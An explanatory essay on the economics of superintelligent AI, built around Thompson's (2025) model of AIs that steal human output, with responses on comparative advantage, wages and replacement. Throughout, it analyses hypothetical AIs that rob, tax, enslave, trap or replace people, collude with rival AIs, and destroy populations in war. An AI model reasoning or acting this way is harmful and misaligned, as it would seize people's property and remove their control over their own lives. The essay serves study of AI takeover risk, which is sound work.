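If AIs ran the courts and police, people would need some other protection for what they own. Rivalry between AIs might provide it, because people could leave an AI that robbed them and move to another's territory. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) makes this argument about AIs that act for themselves, want resources that people own and give human welfare no weight.

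### A market for theft

Thompson's example is an AI that needs zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it or steal it. In the first version of the model, governments can still take the zinc back and punish the AI, for instance by limiting its electricity. They will do so only if people would lose more if the theft went unpunished than if it were punished. If people would lose 8 from the theft and 5 from punishing it, the threat is believable and the AI buys its zinc. If they would lose 12 from punishing it, the AI knows that nobody will act, so it steals.

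Thompson then makes the AIs too strong for any government to punish. Several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and none can steal in another's. Each year the local AI can take everything people produce or only part of it. If it ever takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's territory for good. Three payoffs matter:

- *S* is what the AI gets in a year when it takes everything.
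- *T* is what it gets in a year when it takes part and people stay.
- *s* is what it can still take each year after people have fled.

*S* is the largest and *s* the smallest. Buying zinc would earn the AI less than any of them, so it never buys.

If δ is again the discount factor, taking part every year is worth *T*/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth *S* this year and *s* in every later year, or *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ) in total. The AI does at least as well by taking part when

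δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is the extra zinc the AI gets this year by taking everything. With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, the condition is 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI restrains itself if its discount factor is at least 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, taking part is worth 60 and taking everything is worth only 28. The same formula applies to collusion between sellers, with cheating in place of theft.

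Even with this restraint, people lose 6 of their 10 units every year and get nothing in return. They flee only if the rival would take less than everything. Thompson suggests that a rival might do so because it needs less zinc, is more benevolent or is better suited to stealing.

### Without a rival to flee to

If one AI dominates all the others, people cannot leave it for a rival. Thompson argues that even then the AI has a reason not to take everything, because people who have lost everything will produce less next year. The condition for restraint is the same, but *s* is now small because production falls rather than because people leave. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting claim on a country's output has an interest in keeping the country productive.

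Such an AI would tax people, and it might even limit its own powers. Suppose people produce 10 units when the AI takes 6. If a binding promise to take only half encouraged them to produce 14, the AI would get 7.

This restraint depends on the AI being patient, which Thompson expects of a digital AI because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups. Some safety researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the near future, since these might seek less power or resist shutdown less. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI of this kind would have less reason to leave people anything.

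A dominant AI might also enslave people. Thompson replies that a patient AI would still feed, educate and provide medical care for its slaves if that increased what it could extract from them. By the same logic, it would stop caring for anyone too old or ill to produce more than their care consumed.

In Thompson's bleakest scenario, the AI meets people only once and has no interest in their future. It will steal whatever it finds, so people produce only enough to live on. But the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson bases this argument on Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

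Suppose a delivery of zinc is worth 5 units to the AI, while ignoring people and doing something else is worth 3. The AI compensates people in advance if it values a unit at delivery at no less than 0.6 units today. People then deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. This works only if the AI must give them something it can't take back, such as a meal or a vaccination, and can't force them to work. The second condition is doubtful if the AI is strong enough to enslave them.

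Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), welcomed the paper as a contribution to a thin literature but didn't judge whether it is right. The main objections come from people writing more generally about trade with AI.

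### Whether people could leave

Fleeing hurts an AI only if people can take their production with them. Suppose people produce 10 units a year, and after a theft a share *m* of that production moves away. The AI can then take 10 × (1 − *m*) each year. If 80% moves, the AI restrains itself when its discount factor is at least 0.5, as before. If half moves, the discount factor must be at least 0.8, and if less than 40% moves, no discount factor is high enough. Engineers could perhaps take most of their work with them, but zinc miners could not, because they can't move the deposit.

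An AI could also stop people from leaving. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and its government responded by building the Berlin Wall.

People who escaped one AI would still need a rival to let them in. Newcomers need land and energy, and an AI that expected to gain less from their work than from using those resources itself would turn them away. The number of rivals also matters. If there are only two AIs and people have sworn never to return to the first, the second no longer has to compete for them and can treat them as a dominant AI would.

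The rivals might also collude, as some current AI agents have done in simulated markets. They could agree to send back anyone who fled, or all take the same share. English landowners tried something similar after the Black Death, when workers were scarce and could demand more. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages at their pre-plague level and restricted workers' freedom to change employers. Wages still rose over the following decades, partly because employers broke the law to attract workers. AIs that could read each other's code might keep such an agreement better than the landowners did.

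Thompson treats collusion as one way people could become trapped, so the AIs would tax them as a single dominant AI would. In the model, collusion therefore makes people poorer but does not cause a catastrophe, as long as the AIs are patient and still want what people produce.

### Comparative advantage and a living income

Thompson argues that an AI would want human output even if it could do everything better itself. Its computing power might be more useful for designing spacecraft than for producing zinc, so it would gain by leaving the zinc to people. This is comparative advantage, the principle that each side should do the work for which it gives up the least.

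In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith imagines a unit of computing power that can do either $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of engineering in an hour. A human doctor can do only $200 worth of medical work in that time. The AI is the better doctor, but using it for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medical work, so the AI should do the engineering and the human should treat the patients.

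But the doctor also needs food, housing and power. Suppose the land and energy that support her for an hour could run another fifth of a unit of computing power, which would do $400 worth of engineering. An AI would then pay up to $400 for them, twice what she can earn in that hour. Comparative advantage still implies that she should treat patients for as long as she survives, but it doesn't ensure that she can earn enough to live.

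Smith recognises this problem. The argument for well-paid human work holds if AI is limited by something people don't need, such as chips. An AI with no more chips to run then has no use for extra land or energy. Smith thinks chips could remain the main limit, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. If energy became the limit instead, AI's owners might bid up its price until people couldn't afford food. Smith mentions that cash crops are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

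Smith therefore favours laws that keep data centres from using too much land and energy, and expects most governments to step in if lives are at stake. But in Thompson's harder cases, no government is strong enough to enforce such a law against the AIs.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains why wages might have no floor at subsistence. When all workers are human and wages fall too low to live on, people die, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. If AIs can do the same work, labour stays plentiful, and the lowest possible wage depends on the cost of running an AI. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

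Barnett adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. This works where the law protects human property, but the AIs Thompson describes can take people's shares and land as easily as they can take zinc.

People could also lose the tools that make their work valuable. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that if a superintelligence gets more out of every machine than people do, it will outbid them for machines and leave them with what they can earn with their bare hands. Suppose a digger adds $100 an hour to output when an AI runs it and $40 when a person does. The AI can pay more than $40 an hour to rent it, so the person has to dig by hand.

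Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee people any important kind of work, because an AI economy would be like a country much larger than its trading partner. Restrepo points out that in the original theory, such a country can end up making both goods and setting their relative price.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models an economy with several kinds of agent and reaches the bleaker result that, in every equilibrium, AIs more powerful than everyone else bring no economic benefit to people or weaker AIs. This challenges the cases in which Thompson's AI buys zinc. It is less of a challenge to the cases in which the AI takes part of people's output, since people already get nothing in return.

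### When a patient AI would replace people

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even if an AI that no longer needs people could leave them alone at almost no loss to itself, that is not enough reason to expect it to. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for the earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he won't give that much to everyone who asks.

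People could offer to pay for the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that they would have to sell the AI something it couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere, and that an AI could probably do more with the sunlight than people could. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but after cars arrived, a horse's work was often worth less than its feed.

Thompson's model has no option for the AI to replace people, but one is easy to add. Suppose the AI can take this year's 10 units and spend 20 on machines that work the land from next year. The machines produce 9 units a year after running costs. The table compares this with the original choices.

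| Discount factor | Take everything | Take part | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.3 | 10 | −4 |
| 0.7 | 14.7 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 71 |

The impatient AI takes everything, the moderately patient one takes only some, and the most patient one replaces people. The AI restrains itself only if its discount factor is between 0.5 and about 0.84. If the machines cost 5 instead of 20, it never restrains itself. Patience, which protects people in Thompson's model, can therefore endanger them once an AI can build its own workers. People's threat to leave no longer helps either, because the AI wants the land.

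An AI might hesitate to destroy human civilisation if it could need it later. *Against Coercion* (2026) notes that safety researchers have discussed how an AI could get around this by keeping a digital copy of civilisation, which would preserve whatever it might want from people without the risks they pose or the resources they use.

Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example by polluting. People could pay it to pollute less, and the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But such an AI may not want anything people can offer. They might own land or machines it could use, but it could just take those.

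*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that comparative advantage leads an AI to trade with people who already have some other protection, but doesn't make unprotected people any safer. Trade between strong and weak countries is a poor guide to how an AI would treat people, because an invading country usually wants the population and infrastructure, which are slow and difficult to rebuild. An AI with its own robots might want only the land.

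Other AIs could help protect people. *Against Coercion* proposes giving AIs legal ownership of their weights and the computing power they run on. The AIs would then have a reason to uphold the law, since it would protect them from one another and from people. An AI might hesitate to violate people's property rights if doing so made its own less secure. But the AIs could also write a law that protected only AIs, and people would be unable to stop them.

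### Rivals at war

Thompson's AIs compete for people's output but don't attack one another. War would make each of them less patient. If an AI sees a 60% chance each year of losing its territory, a unit of output next year is worth at most 0.4 units today. In the original example, taking only part of the output is then worth 10 and taking all of it is worth 11.3, so even an AI that could live forever takes everything.

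Competition can have the same effect without a war. *On eating the sun* argues that AIs acting together might be somewhat careful about hard-to-reverse decisions, although they would probably still turn the sun into machines. Uncoordinated AIs would each have a strong incentive to turn resources into machines quickly, because having more machines than the others would be an advantage. On this account, people might be slightly safer under one dominant AI than among several racing one another.

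Rival AIs also have a reason to deny each other useful people. In 1941 the Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 factories east, along with many of their workers, and destroyed much of what it couldn't move before the Germans arrived. An AI that expected to retreat could likewise move workers and factories and destroy what it couldn't take.

Suppose an AI is certain to lose its territory next year, and its rival would take 6 units of zinc a year from the people there from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, that zinc is worth 54 units today. An AI that only wanted zinc for itself would give up nothing to prevent this. An AI whose goals were completely opposed to its rival's would give up as much as 54 units to destroy the mines, or to remove or kill the miners.

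Rivals with completely opposed goals therefore have no reason to collude in keeping people trapped, but they have the most reason to destroy whatever might flee to the other side, including people. They might still agree to spare each other's populations, and each would have a reason to honour that agreement as long as it expected to keep its own territory and still wanted what its people produced.
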